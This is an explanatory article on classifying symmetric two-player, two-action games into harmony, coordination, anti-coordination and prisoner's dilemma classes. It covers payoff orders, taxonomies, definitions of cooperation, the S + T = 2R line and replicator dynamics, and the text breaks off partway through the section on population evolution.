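# Whether cooperation can be stable in harmony, coordination and anti-coordination games

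## How are two-player, two-action games sorted into harmony, coordination and anti-coordination games?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Its smallest useful case has two players with two actions each. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long used this case to study cooperation, most often through the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. With other payoffs, cooperating can be the better choice against a cooperator, against a defector, or against both. Whether cooperation can last depends first on which of these holds.

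### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of game theory for physicists, describe a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoff that each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome; in biology it stands for reproductive success. Both players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. In a symmetric game the two have the same actions and face the same payoffs, so four numbers describe everything. This is what a player earns:

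| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R | S |
| Player defects | T | P |

The letters R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. These names come from the prisoner's dilemma and fit some of the other games poorly, but the letters have become standard. By convention, "cooperate" is usually the action that both players would prefer they both take, so R is greater than P.

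An action is a best reply if no other action earns more against what the partner is doing. It is dominant if it earns strictly more than the other action whatever the partner does, so a player with a dominant action does not need to predict the partner's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = -1, T = 1.4 and P = 0, defection is dominant because it earns 1.4 rather than 1 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than -1 against a defector.

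Most games have no dominant action, so the central idea for analyzing them is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is strict if a player who changed alone would lose. John Nash introduced the concept in 1950, though Szabó and Fáth trace a restricted version to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who used it in 1838 to work out how much two competing firms would produce. A Nash equilibrium is stable only against one player changing at a time, and both players may still do better by changing together. This is why mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

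Players may choose one action (a pure strategy) or randomise by giving each action a probability (a mixed strategy). Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

### The two-sign test

The equilibria of a symmetric game with two actions can be found from the signs of R - T and S - P. Cooperating earns more than defecting against a cooperator if R - T is positive, and against a defector if S - P is positive.

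Szabó and Fáth show that only the differences R - T and P - S affect the equilibria. Suppose a player receives an extra 10 units whenever the partner cooperates, regardless of the player's own action. Both entries in the first column rise by 10, so the gap between them and the best reply stay the same. One can therefore subtract T from the first column and S from the second without changing the equilibria, which leaves a table with R - T in one corner, P - S in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere.

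In a harmony game, R - T and S - P are both positive, so cooperation is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, both are negative, so defection is dominant and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In a coordination game, R - T is positive and S - P is negative, so each player does better by matching the other's action, and both matching outcomes are equilibria. In an anti-coordination game, R - T is negative and S - P is positive, so each player does better by choosing the opposite of the other's action, and the two unmatched outcomes are equilibria.

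The last two classes have a mixed equilibrium as well. Let the partner cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then earns qR + (1 - q)S on average and defecting earns qT + (1 - q)P, so the advantage of cooperating is

q(R - T) + (1 - q)(S - P).

When the two differences have the same sign, this expression keeps that sign for every q. When the signs differ, it passes through zero at

q\* = (P - S) / [(P - S) + (R - T)].

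A player whose partner cooperates with probability q\* earns the same from either action. If both players cooperate with that probability, they are in equilibrium, but never a strict one, because either player alone could change their probability without losing anything. Cooperating is the better action when the partner cooperates more often than q\* in a coordination game, or less often than q\* in an anti-coordination game.

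| Class | R - T | S - P | Better reply | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | + | + | Cooperate | Mutual cooperation (strict) |
| Coordination | + | - | Match the partner | Mutual cooperation (strict); mutual defection (strict); both cooperate with probability q\* |
| Anti-coordination | - | + | Do the opposite | One cooperates and the other defects, in either arrangement (both strict); both cooperate with probability q\* |
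| Prisoner's dilemma | - | - | Defect | Mutual defection (strict) |

In an anti-coordination game, the mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both players follow the same strategy. This makes it more important than its lack of strictness suggests, because two strangers with nothing to tell them apart have no obvious way to decide who will cooperate and who will defect.

Some authors count three classes instead of four. Szabó and Fáth put harmony games and the prisoner's dilemma together in a "pure dominance" class, and *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the same grouping. This is right if we consider only equilibria, because swapping the labels of the two actions turns a dominant defection into a dominant cooperation. The convention that R is above P separates the two games, since the dominant action then leads to the better of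 the two matching outcomes in harmony and to the worse one in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Twelve payoff orders

If no two payoffs are equal, there are 24 ways to rank R, S, T and P, and 12 of them have R above P. The two signs classify one of these 12 as a prisoner's dilemma, three as coordination games, three as anti-coordination games and five as harmony games.

| Class | Payoffs, best to worst | Usual name | Story |
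|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Prisoner's dilemma | Police question two suspects separately. Each shortens their own sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, but both would serve less if both kept silent. |
| Coordination | R, T, P, S | Stag hunt | A stag takes two hunters and a hare only one. Whoever goes after the stag alone comes home with nothing. |
| Coordination | R, P, T, S | Assurance | Two firms gain by moving to a better technical standard together. A firm that moves alone does worst of all. |
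| Coordination | R, P, S, T | Coordination game | Two friends who cannot reach each other pick one of two cafés. They mainly want to meet, and one café is nicer. |
| Anti-coordination | T, R, S, P | Chicken, snowdrift or hawk-dove | Two drivers sit behind a snowdrift. Each hopes the other will shovel, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck. |
| Anti-coordination | T, S, R, P | Leader | Two drivers wait at a junction. Whoever goes first gets away soonest; if both wait they lose time, and if both go they collide. |
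| Anti-coordination | S, T, R, P | Hero | Two friends want to spend the evening together, each at their own favourite place. One of them has to give way. |
| Harmony | R, S, T, P or R, T, S, P | Harmony | Two neighbours can drain their fields. The work pays for itself and dries the other's field too. |
| Harmony | R, S, P, T | No common name | |
| Harmony | S, R, P, T | Deadlock | Two states each want to keep their weapons whatever the other does, and prefer both keeping them to both giving them up. |
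| Harmony | S, R, T, P | No common name | |

The everyday meaning of "cooperate" fits the leader and hero games poorly. In the leader story, cooperating means waiting. In the hero story, it means insisting on one's own favourite place, and the friend who gives way is labelled the defector.

Deadlock is a harmony game if its dominant action is called "cooperate", which gives the order S, R, P, T. Some papers keep the original labels. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), for instance, gives the order as T, P, R, S, with defection dominant and also better for both players. That order cannot occur on the paper's own axes, which fix R at 1 and P at 0, but the relabelled order can. Papers also differ in which games they call "harmony". The same paper uses the name only for R, S, T, P, while *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) also includes R, T,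 S, P. All five harmony orders have the same two signs and the same equilibrium.

### The games on a plane

Four payoffs are more than one needs. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes the units of measurement and leaves every comparison intact. Subtracting P from each payoff and dividing by R - P sets R to 1 and P to 0, and the game becomes a point with two coordinates:

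S becomes (S - P) / (R - P), and T becomes (T - P) / (R - P).

*Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* notes that such rescaling preserves both the Nash equilibria and the resting points of evolutionary models. The forum post *pd alikes in two dimensions* adds that the method fails when R equals P, because it would divide by zero.

On this plane the two-sign test is a matter of which side of two lines a point falls on. With S running to the right and T upwards, the lines S = 0 and T = 1 cut the plane into four quadrants. The prisoner's dilemma lies at the upper left, coordination at the lower left, anti-coordination at the upper right and harmony at the lower right. (Many papers swap the axes, which moves harmony to the upper left.) Six examples, one for each of the best-known names:

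| Game | (S, T) | R - T | S - P | q\* | Average payoff in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-1, 1.4) | -0.4 | -1 | none | none |
| Stag hunt | (-1, 0.5) | 0.5 | -1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chicken | (0.4, 1.4) | -0.4 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.7 |
| Harmony | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | none | none |
| Leader | (1.5, 2) | -1 | 1.5 | 3/5 | 1.2 |
| Hero | (2, 1.5) | -0.5 | 2 | 4/5 | 1.2 |

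The first four games sit at the corners of a rectangle, and each differs from its neighbours in a single payoff. Raising T in the harmony game from 0.5 to 1.4 gives chicken, while lowering S from 0.4 to -1 instead gives the stag hunt. Leader and hero are mirror images across the diagonal S = T. Both lie to the right of the line S = 1, because even a player who cooperates against a defector earns more than R. Models of cooperation often leave this region out. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, for example, restricts S to between -1 and 1 and T to between 0 and 2, a square it calls the standard configuration space. Every anti-coordination game in that square is a form of chicken, so results from the square do not necessarily apply to leader and hero.

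Equilibria can appear or vanish when a point crosses a boundary between classes. In a stag hunt with S fixed at -1, raising T moves the mixed equilibrium from q\* = 2/3 to 0.91 when T is 0.9, and to 1 when T is 1. There it merges with mutual cooperation, which is no longer strict. Above T = 1, neither is an equilibrium, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The simulations in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* follow a similar path. They set R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and vary T from 1 to 5. In rescaled terms, S stays at -0.5 while T runs from 0 to 2, and the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when rescaled T passes 1, which is 3 in the original payoffs.

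### How the taxonomies developed

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer made the first full catalogue that included asymmetric games. It covered every game in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations. Many differ only in how the actions are named, and treating those as the same game leaves 144. Of these, 12 look the same to both players, and they are the payoff orders listed above. The other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in who plays which role, which leaves 78 games in total.

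Rapoport and Guyer also proposed a procedure for predicting each game's "natural outcome", which Avrashi, Givon and Fischer (2025) describe in *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*. A player with a dominant action takes it. If neither player has one, and only one outcome is Pareto-efficient (no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other), the players settle on that outcome. If neither rule applies, each player chooses the maximin action, the one whose worst result is least bad.

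For symmetric games, the procedure yields mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual cooperation in all the others. But mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the three anti-coordination games. Cooperating is the cautious choice there because it rules out P, the lowest payoff, but each player would gain by defecting if the other kept cooperating. Rapoport and Guyer therefore put these games in a separate category. They put the stag hunt with the "no conflict" games because both players like mutual cooperation best. The natural outcome thus adds a prediction to the two-sign test, but in coordination games it leaves out the second strict equilibrium, mutual defection.

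A year later, *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* (Rapoport, 1967) looked at what happens when one player leaves the natural outcome. In chicken, with the example payoffs, the player who shifts to defection rises from 1 to 1.4 and pushes the partner down from 1 to 0.4. Rapoport calls this player the exploiter. In the leader game both gain, and the one who shifts gains more, 2 against 1.5. In the hero game both gain, and the one who shifts gains less, 1.5 against 2. The prisoner's dilemma has a martyr, who shifts from mutual defection to cooperation, falls from 0 to -1 and lifts the partner to 1.4. Each case has a counterpressure, because if both players shift, both lose in the first three games and both gain in the fourth. These archetypes separate three games that the two signs group together. In chicken, S is below R. In leader and hero, both S and T are above R, but T is higher than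 S in leader and lower in hero.

Rapoport set the other eight symmetric games aside as trivial, reasoning that both players prefer the same outcome. That is true of six of them. In the other two, deadlock and the harmony order S, R, T, P, each player would most like to be the only one cooperating. These two are still easy games because both players have a dominant action, and no other outcome is better for both than the one these actions produce.

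Goforth and Robinson arranged the games in a "periodic table" by nearness. Two games are neighbours if swapping two of one player's adjacently ranked payoffs, such as the best and second best, turns one game into the other. Making the same swap for both players turns one symmetric game into another. Swapping the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives the stag hunt, swapping the bottom two gives chicken, and swapping the middle two gives deadlock. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) points out that the arrangement also groups games with the same number of dominant strategies and equilibria, and that ties fit in as half-completed swaps. Used alongside the two-sign test, the arrangement shows which small errors in measuring payoffs would put a real situation in another class.

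Later maps covered only the symmetric games. Huertas-Rosero (2004), in *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games*, drew the whole space of these games in two dimensions, partly to measure what fraction of them has a given property.

One can also ask why the signs come out as they do. Any two-player game is the sum of a game of common interest, in which both players always receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For a symmetric game the common part replaces S and T by their average, and the zero-sum part contains what is left over. The temptation to defect on a cooperator then has two components:

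T - R = [(S + T)/2 - R] + (T - S)/2.

The bracket is the pull of common interest, and the last term is the pull of conflict. In the example prisoner's dilemma, these are -0.8 and 1.2 against a cooperator, so common interest favours cooperation but conflict outweighs it. Against a defector they are -0.2 and 1.2, with the same result. In chicken, conflict outweighs common interest against a cooperator (-0.1 and 0.5) but not against a defector (-0.9 and 0.5). In leader and hero, the pull of common interest towards defecting on a cooperator is positive, at 0.75, because an unmatched pair earns more in total than two cooperators do. The split therefore shows that R - T has the same sign in the prisoner's dilemma and leader for different reasons, and it also shows how strong each pull is.

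Avrashi and colleagues extended the Rapoport-Guyer scheme to games with ties, of which there are 648, for a total of 726. They then added a second criterion, the player's belief about how similar the partner is. Let p be the chance, in the player's own estimation, that the partner will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 - p)S and defecting pP + (1 - p)T, so cooperation looks better once p exceeds

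(T - S) / (T - S + R - P).

The threshold is 0.71 in the example prisoner's dilemma, 0.6 in the stag hunt, 0.5 in chicken, 0.33 in leader and 0.09 in harmony. Hero has none, because cooperating looks better at any p. The similarity rule groups games differently from the two-sign test because it compares payoffs along the diagonals (R with P and S with T) rather than within a column (R with T and S with P).

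It is debatable whether a player should reason this way. In a prisoner's dilemma between players who choose independently, a player's choice doesn't affect the partner's, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does. The rule recommends cooperation only to someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the partner's. It has more support as a description of behaviour. Avrashi and colleagues cite experiments, largely from their own group, in which it predicted choices in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the battle of the sexes. Their work also shows that games with the same ranking of payoffs can have very different thresholds. In a stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, changing the 4 to 100 lowers the threshold to 0.02, and changing the 1 to -100 raises it to 0.98.

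*The phase space of symmetric 2x2 games* (Falmagne, 2026) draws the boundaries of Nash equilibria, Pareto efficiency, maximin choices and the social optimum on the plane, for all 12 payoff orders and for real-valued payoffs. Two-dimensional maps already existed, and the paper's contribution is to put these properties on one map. The map shows, for instance, that the best outcome for the pair may change within a region where the equilibria stay the same. The two-sign test cannot detect this change, so mutual cooperation is not always the efficient outcome even where the test favours it.

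### Two meanings of repeated play

The analysis so far covers players who meet once. Claims about stable cooperation usually concern many meetings, and the phrase "a population plays the game repeatedly" can mean two different things.

It may mean a long series of one-shot games between strangers. Each individual has a fixed action, or a fixed probability of cooperating, and meets a random new partner each time. Nobody knows what their partner did before, and nobody meets the same partner again. If a share x of a large population cooperates, a cooperator earns xR + (1 - x)S on average. This is the earlier formula for a partner who randomises, with x in place of q, so the mixed equilibrium corresponds to a population in which a fraction q\* cooperates. The players do not need to reason. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) traces this approach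 to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, who reinterpreted payoffs as changes in reproductive capacity. Successful strategies then spread, at a rate that biologists usually model with the replicator equation.

In the other sense the same two players meet round after round and remember what happened. The whole series is then one large game, and a strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every possible history. Such plans multiply quickly. A player who remembers only the last round faces four possible histories and has 2 to the power of 4, or 16, deterministic plans, leaving aside the opening move. With two rounds of memory there are 65,536. Later payoffs usually count for less than early ones, and in Szabó and Fáth's formulation each further round multiplies the weight by a discount factor

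δ = (1 - chance that the game ends) / (1 + interest rate).

With a 5% chance of ending after each round and no interest, δ is 0.95 and the pair can expect 20 rounds.

The distinction matters because players who remember earlier rounds can use strategies that strangers cannot. They can answer defection with defection, and if they are patient enough, this threat can sustain mutual cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no cooperative equilibrium when played once. They can also take turns. In the leader example, a pair that swaps roles every round averages 1.75 each, compared with 1 for constant mutual cooperation. *How individuals learn to take turns*, a study of drivers' route choices and related games, predicts only simultaneous cooperation in repeated stag hunt and harmony games, but either simultaneous or alternating cooperation in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, depending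 on the payoffs.

Many evolutionary models combine the two. Individuals have strategies for the repeated game, are matched with a random partner, play many rounds with that partner, and reproduce according to their total payoff.

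## What counts as cooperation, and is it always the best outcome for both players?

"Cooperate" is only a label until a rule specifies which of the two actions it refers to. By the usual convention, it is the action that gives a higher payoff when both players choose it, so the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is higher than the payoff for mutual defection (P). Other rules define cooperation by the action's effect on the partner, or by which player gets the lower payoff when the two choose differently. These rules pick the same action in the prisoner's dilemma but not in every game, so the claim that cooperation is stable in a given game can be true under one rule and meaningless under another.

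### Rules for naming an action

If mutual "cooperation" gives a lower payoff than mutual "defection", one can swap the names. The convention that R is greater than P therefore excludes only games in which R equals P, as Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) note in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*. All six example games satisfy it by construction. The convention doesn't show whether one player's cooperation is good for the other, because it compares two outcomes that differ in both players' actions.

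If a player switches from defecting to cooperating while the partner's action stays the same, a cooperating partner's payoff changes from S to R, and a defecting partner's from P to T. Cooperating therefore helps the partner in both cases if R is above S and T is above P. In *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, Peña and Nöldeke (2023) count an action as cooperative if both R is above P and choosing the action never lowers a partner's payoff and sometimes raises it.

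| Game | (S, T) | Effect on a cooperating partner, R - S | Effect on a defecting partner, T - P | T above S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-1, 1.4) | 2 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Stag hunt | (-1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Chicken | (0.4, 1.4) | 0.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Harmony | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Leader | (1.5, 2) | -0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Hero | (2, 1.5) | -1 | 1.5 | No |

Leader and hero have no cooperative action in Peña and Nöldeke's sense, because neither action in these games always helps the partner. In the leader story, a driver who waits at the junction helps one who is about to go, but wastes the time of one who is also waiting. Calling going the cooperative action instead does not work either, because two drivers who both go will collide.

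Hübner and colleagues also require T to be above S, so that the cooperator earns less than the defector in a mixed pair. They take their conditions from an analysis of altruism by Kerr, Godfrey-Smith and Feldman (2004). Under the four conditions (R above P, R above S, T above P, T above S), a player gets its two best payoffs when its partner cooperates. Four of the 12 payoff orders meet all four conditions: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken, and the harmony order R, T, S, P. Leader fails because S exceeds R, and hero fails because S exceeds both R and T.

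The extra condition, T above S, removes only one order that passes the helping test, the harmony order R, S, T, P. The example harmony game at (0.4, 0.5) meets the condition and its mirror image at (0.5, 0.4) does not, although cooperation is dominant and helpful in both. The condition compares the two players' payoffs with each other, whereas a player choosing an action compares T with R, or S with P. It matters most where success is measured relative to one's own partner.

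Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, names the strategies only by requiring that T be greater than S, which reverses the names in hero. The friend who gives way and goes to the other's favourite place becomes the cooperator, as in ordinary speech. However, mutual "cooperation", with each friend alone at the other's favourite place, becomes the worst outcome of the game.

None of these rules requires cooperation to lower the cooperator's own payoff. Biologists who study altruism often require this. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, considers only acts that lower the actor's own fitness, and finds that chicken, leader and hero cannot represent them. In the example chicken game, a player whose partner defects gains 0.4 by cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the six example games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff whatever the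 partner does.

### When a game is a dilemma

The four conditions of Hübner and colleagues are meant to define a social dilemma, a conflict between individual and collective interest. But the example harmony game meets all four, even though no player has a reason to defect. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that the case is trivial, since players need only cooperate every time. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) uses a wider definition, which requires R above P and at least one of T above R, P above S and T above S. Eight of the 12 payoff orders satisfy it, including leader, hero and the same harmony order.

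Peña and Nöldeke start from outcomes instead. They define the social optimum as the probability of cooperating that would give the highest average payoff if everyone used it. They call a game a social dilemma if it has an evolutionarily stable strategy (one that, once common, earns more than any rare alternative) that differs from the social optimum, and a cooperative dilemma if it also has a cooperative action. They prove that the only two-player cooperative dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. This definition rightly excludes the example harmony game, because its only stable strategy is already the best one. It also keeps the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is stable but players may be stuck in mutual defection.

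### Deadlock and the exchange of labels

The naming rules differ most in deadlock. In the donation game, each player may give up an amount c to give the partner a benefit b. Two givers earn b - c each and two refusers earn 0. If only one gives, the giver earns -c and the receiver b. With b = 3 and c = 1, giving helps the partner and two givers earn 2 each, so giving is named "cooperate" under every rule above. Refusing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

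If the cost rises to 4, giving still adds 3 to the partner's payoff and refusing is still dominant, but two givers now get -1 each. This game is called deadlock. It becomes a harmony game under the convention that R is greater than P, because "cooperate" then refers to refusing instead of giving. Under Peña and Nöldeke's definition, the game has no cooperative action, because giving helps the partner but both players do better if they both refuse than if they both give.

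The claim that cooperation always wins in harmony games is therefore true partly because of how the actions are named. It means that the dominant action leads to the better of the two matched outcomes. That action also helps the partner in every case only in the orders R, S, T, P and R, T, S, P. In deadlock it always harms the partner, and in the other two harmony orders the effect depends on what the partner does.

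Players in a "harmony" game aren't necessarily content, either. In deadlock and in the game with payoff order S, R, T, P, each player would rather be the only one cooperating. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* calls such games "strongly stable", meaning that neither player gets the highest payoff, but neither can do better by switching or threatening to switch.

### The line S + T = 2R

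Even where cooperating helps the partner, mutual cooperation may not be the best that a pair can do. Suppose two players meet twice. If both cooperate both times, each earns 2R. If one cooperates while the other defects, and they then swap roles, each earns S once and T once. Alternation is therefore better for both when

S + T > 2R.

Mutual defection is never the best outcome for both players, because P is below R. Mutual cooperation gives the pair a higher total than one player cooperating while the other defects if 2R > S + T. With R = 1 the boundary is S + T = 2, which *pd alikes in two dimensions* draws as a diagonal sloping down to the right through (1, 1). For a single meeting, comparing totals makes sense only if one player's payoff can be added to the other's. If the players take turns defecting over repeated meetings, each can instead compare their own average, (S + T)/2, with their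 own R.

In a coordination game, T is below R, and S is below P and therefore also below R. S + T is then always less than 2R, so mutual cooperation is the best pattern in every stag hunt. In leader and hero, both S and T exceed R, so alternation is always better. In the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and deadlock, T is above R and S is below it, so S + T can be more or less than 2R. The same is true of the harmony order S, R, T, P, where S is above R and T is below it. In the other three harmony orders, neither S nor T exceeds R, so S + T is always less than 2R.

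This is the average payoff per round from alternating, to compare with 1 for constant mutual cooperation:

| Game | Example below the line | Example above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-1, 1.4): 0.2 | (-0.2, 2.6): 1.2 |
| Stag hunt | (-1, 0.5): -0.25 | None |
| Chicken | (0.4, 1.4): 0.9 | (0.4, 1.8): 1.1 |
| Leader | None | (1.5, 2): 1.75 |
| Hero | None | (2, 1.5): 1.75 |
| Harmony | (0.4, 0.5): 0.45 | (2, 0.5): 1.25 |

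Diminishing returns can make taking turns pay more than mutual cooperation. Stark modifies the donation game so that when both players help, each receives wb instead of b and so earns wb - c. Taking turns then pays more than mutual help if w is below (b + c)/2b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is two-thirds. If w is one-half, two players who always help each other earn 0.5 a round, while two who take turns average 1. Below w = 1/3, mutual help pays less than mutual refusal and the game becomes deadlock. Refusing is then the action called "cooperate", and mutual refusal earns each player 0, although taking turns at helping would still earn them an average of 1 a round.

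Many authors rule out such games. Marshall gives T + S < 2R as a usual part of the definition of the prisoner's dilemma. Hübner and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the prisoner's dilemma but not in their definition of chicken. Stark objects that, because of this exclusion, a group of strategically interesting games has received too little attention.

The restriction that 2R exceeds S + T can also be essential to a result. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) assume it throughout as they study which combinations of a strategy and a norm for judging reputations can sustain cooperation. One step of their proof concerns a meeting between two players with bad reputations. A player who follows the prevailing strategy cooperates, regains a good reputation at once and earns 2R over two rounds. A player who defects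 instead needs both rounds to regain a good reputation and earns T + S. If S + T were greater than 2R, defecting would earn more and this step would fail.

### A harmony game in which cooperation is not the best pattern

Two drivers choose each day between a motorway and a side road. A driver alone on the motorway earns 2, but two drivers there slow each other down and earn 1 each. A driver alone on the side road earns 0.5, and two drivers there earn 0. If "cooperate" means taking the motorway, this is the game (2, 0.5). Taking the motorway is dominant because a driver earns 1 instead of 0.5 if the other driver also takes it, and 2 instead of 0 if not. Both drivers therefore take it and earn 1 each, but they would average 1.25 each if they took turns using the motorway alone.

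Stark calls games with this payoff order Route Choice and uses "cooperate" to mean taking the side road, the action that earns less in a mixed pair. This naming does not change the drivers' problem. He counts a repeated game as a dilemma whenever an equilibrium of the single game falls short of the highest joint payoff, so the two drivers face a dilemma that the two-sign test does not detect. If they know which day is the last, the driver due on the side road that day gains 0.5 by taking the motorway instead. The other driver then has nothing to gain from giving way the day before, and the arrangement unravels back to the first day.

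Strangers cannot take turns, but they would also do better if they used the motorway less. If everyone takes it with probability x, the average payoff is x² + 2.5x(1 - x), which is highest at x = 5/6. The gain is small, from 1 when everyone always takes the motorway to about 1.04, because two drivers who choose independently still end up on the same road much of the time.

This game has too much "cooperation" at equilibrium. Peña and Nöldeke prove that this cannot happen when cooperating never harms the partner, but taking the motorway harms a driver already on it. The same calculation for hero gives an optimum of 0.7, below the equilibrium of 0.8. Leader has the same optimum but an equilibrium of 0.6, so its players cooperate too little.

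Above the line, whether mutual cooperation is stable and whether the best joint outcome is stable are therefore separate questions. Below it, mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome, so the two questions are the same. Hübner and colleagues' proof that reciprocity can sustain full cooperation covers the chicken game at (0.4, 1.8), where alternation would give both players a higher payoff. On the motorway, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of a single meeting but is not the best pattern. In leader and hero, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, while each round of an alternating pattern is one, though this does not show whether a population would find that pattern.

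## How does a population evolve in each class when partners are strangers?

A population may never reach an equilibrium, where behaviour can stay unchanged. Whether it does depends on how individuals change their strategies. In evolutionary models, they inherit or copy those that earn higher payoffs.

### The replicator equation

The model assumes a very large population of strangers who play one-shot games in random pairs, each always cooperating or always defecting. Szabó and Fáth list the remaining assumptions: all individuals have the same payoffs, change strategy by the same rule, ignore the future, and play far more often than they change strategy. Because of the last assumption, an individual's success reflects its average payoff over many partners, so luck in the draw of partners cancels out.

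If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns f_C = xR + (1 - x)S on average and a defector earns f_D = xT + (1 - x)P. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, turned these payoffs into a law of motion by treating them as growth rates. The number of cooperators then grows at the rate f_C, and the whole population grows at the average rate

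f = x f_C + (1 - x) f_D.

The share of cooperators rises if their number grows faster than the population as a whole, so

dx/dt = x(f_C - f).

This is the replicator equation. With two strategies, f_C - f equals (1 - x)(f_C - f_D), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[x(R - T) + (1 - x)(S - P)].

The term in square brackets is the advantage of cooperating over defecting. The factor x(1 - x) affects only the speed of change. It is largest when half the population cooperates and zero when everyone does the same thing.

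Copying leads to the same equation. Suppose that individuals occasionally compare themselves with a random member of the population and, if the other has a higher payoff, switch to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The population can change only when a cooperator and a defector are compared, which happens in a fraction 2x(1 - x) of comparisons, and any switch is then to the strategy with the higher payoff. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, mention this kind of imitation as the reason the equation applies to human societies as well as to natural selection.

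According to Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation to game theory in 1978, and it got its name in 1983. Versions of it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

### Rest points and their stability

A population is at a rest point if its share of cooperators, x, does not change. Two rest points always exist, x = 0 and x = 1, because when everyone uses the same strategy, there is no other strategy to copy. Coordination and anti-coordination games have a third, x = q\*, at which cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff.

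A rest point is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close. It is an attractor if such a population also moves back to it. To test x = 0, suppose that a few cooperators appear among defectors. They meet almost nobody but defectors, so

dx/dt ≈ (S - P)x,

and they multiply if S is above P. At the other end, let y = 1 - x be a small share of defectors among cooperators. Then

dy/dt ≈ (T - R)y,

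and they multiply if T is above R. The two differences from the two-sign test are therefore growth rates. S - P is the growth rate of rare cooperators, and T - R is the growth rate of rare defectors.

At the mixed rest point, a small departure from q\* changes at the rate

q\*(1 - q\*)[(R - T) - (S - P)].

This is positive in a coordination game, so departures from the mixture grow and the mixture is unstable. It is negative in an anti-coordination game, so departures shrink and the mixture is an attractor.

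Rest points and Nash equilibria overlap but are not the same. Universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a rest point only because there are no defectors, and a single one would upset it. The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory covers equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. Every such equilibrium is a rest point, every strict one is an attractor, and every stable rest point is an equilibrium. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets aside the strict equilibria of anti-coordination games because strangers cannot tell which role to take.

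### The four patterns

The example games at the corners of the rectangle combine two values of T with two values of S, so each growth rate takes only two values across the four games.

| Game | (S, T) | Growth rate of rare cooperators, S - P | Growth rate of rare defectors, T - R | Advantage of cooperating at share x | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-1, 1.4) | -1 | 0.4 | 0.6x - 1 | 0 |
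| Stag hunt | (-1, 0.5) | -1 | -0.5 | 1.5x - 1 | 1 if x starts above 2/3, 0 if below |
| Chicken | (0.4, 1.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 - 0.8x | 1/2 |
| Harmony | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1x | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn less than defectors at every x. If 99% of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.98 and a defector 1.39. Defectors spread until almost no cooperators are left, and the average payoff falls from 0.98 to almost 0. Selection doesn't prevent this decline because it depends on the difference between the strategies' payoffs, not on the population's average payoff.

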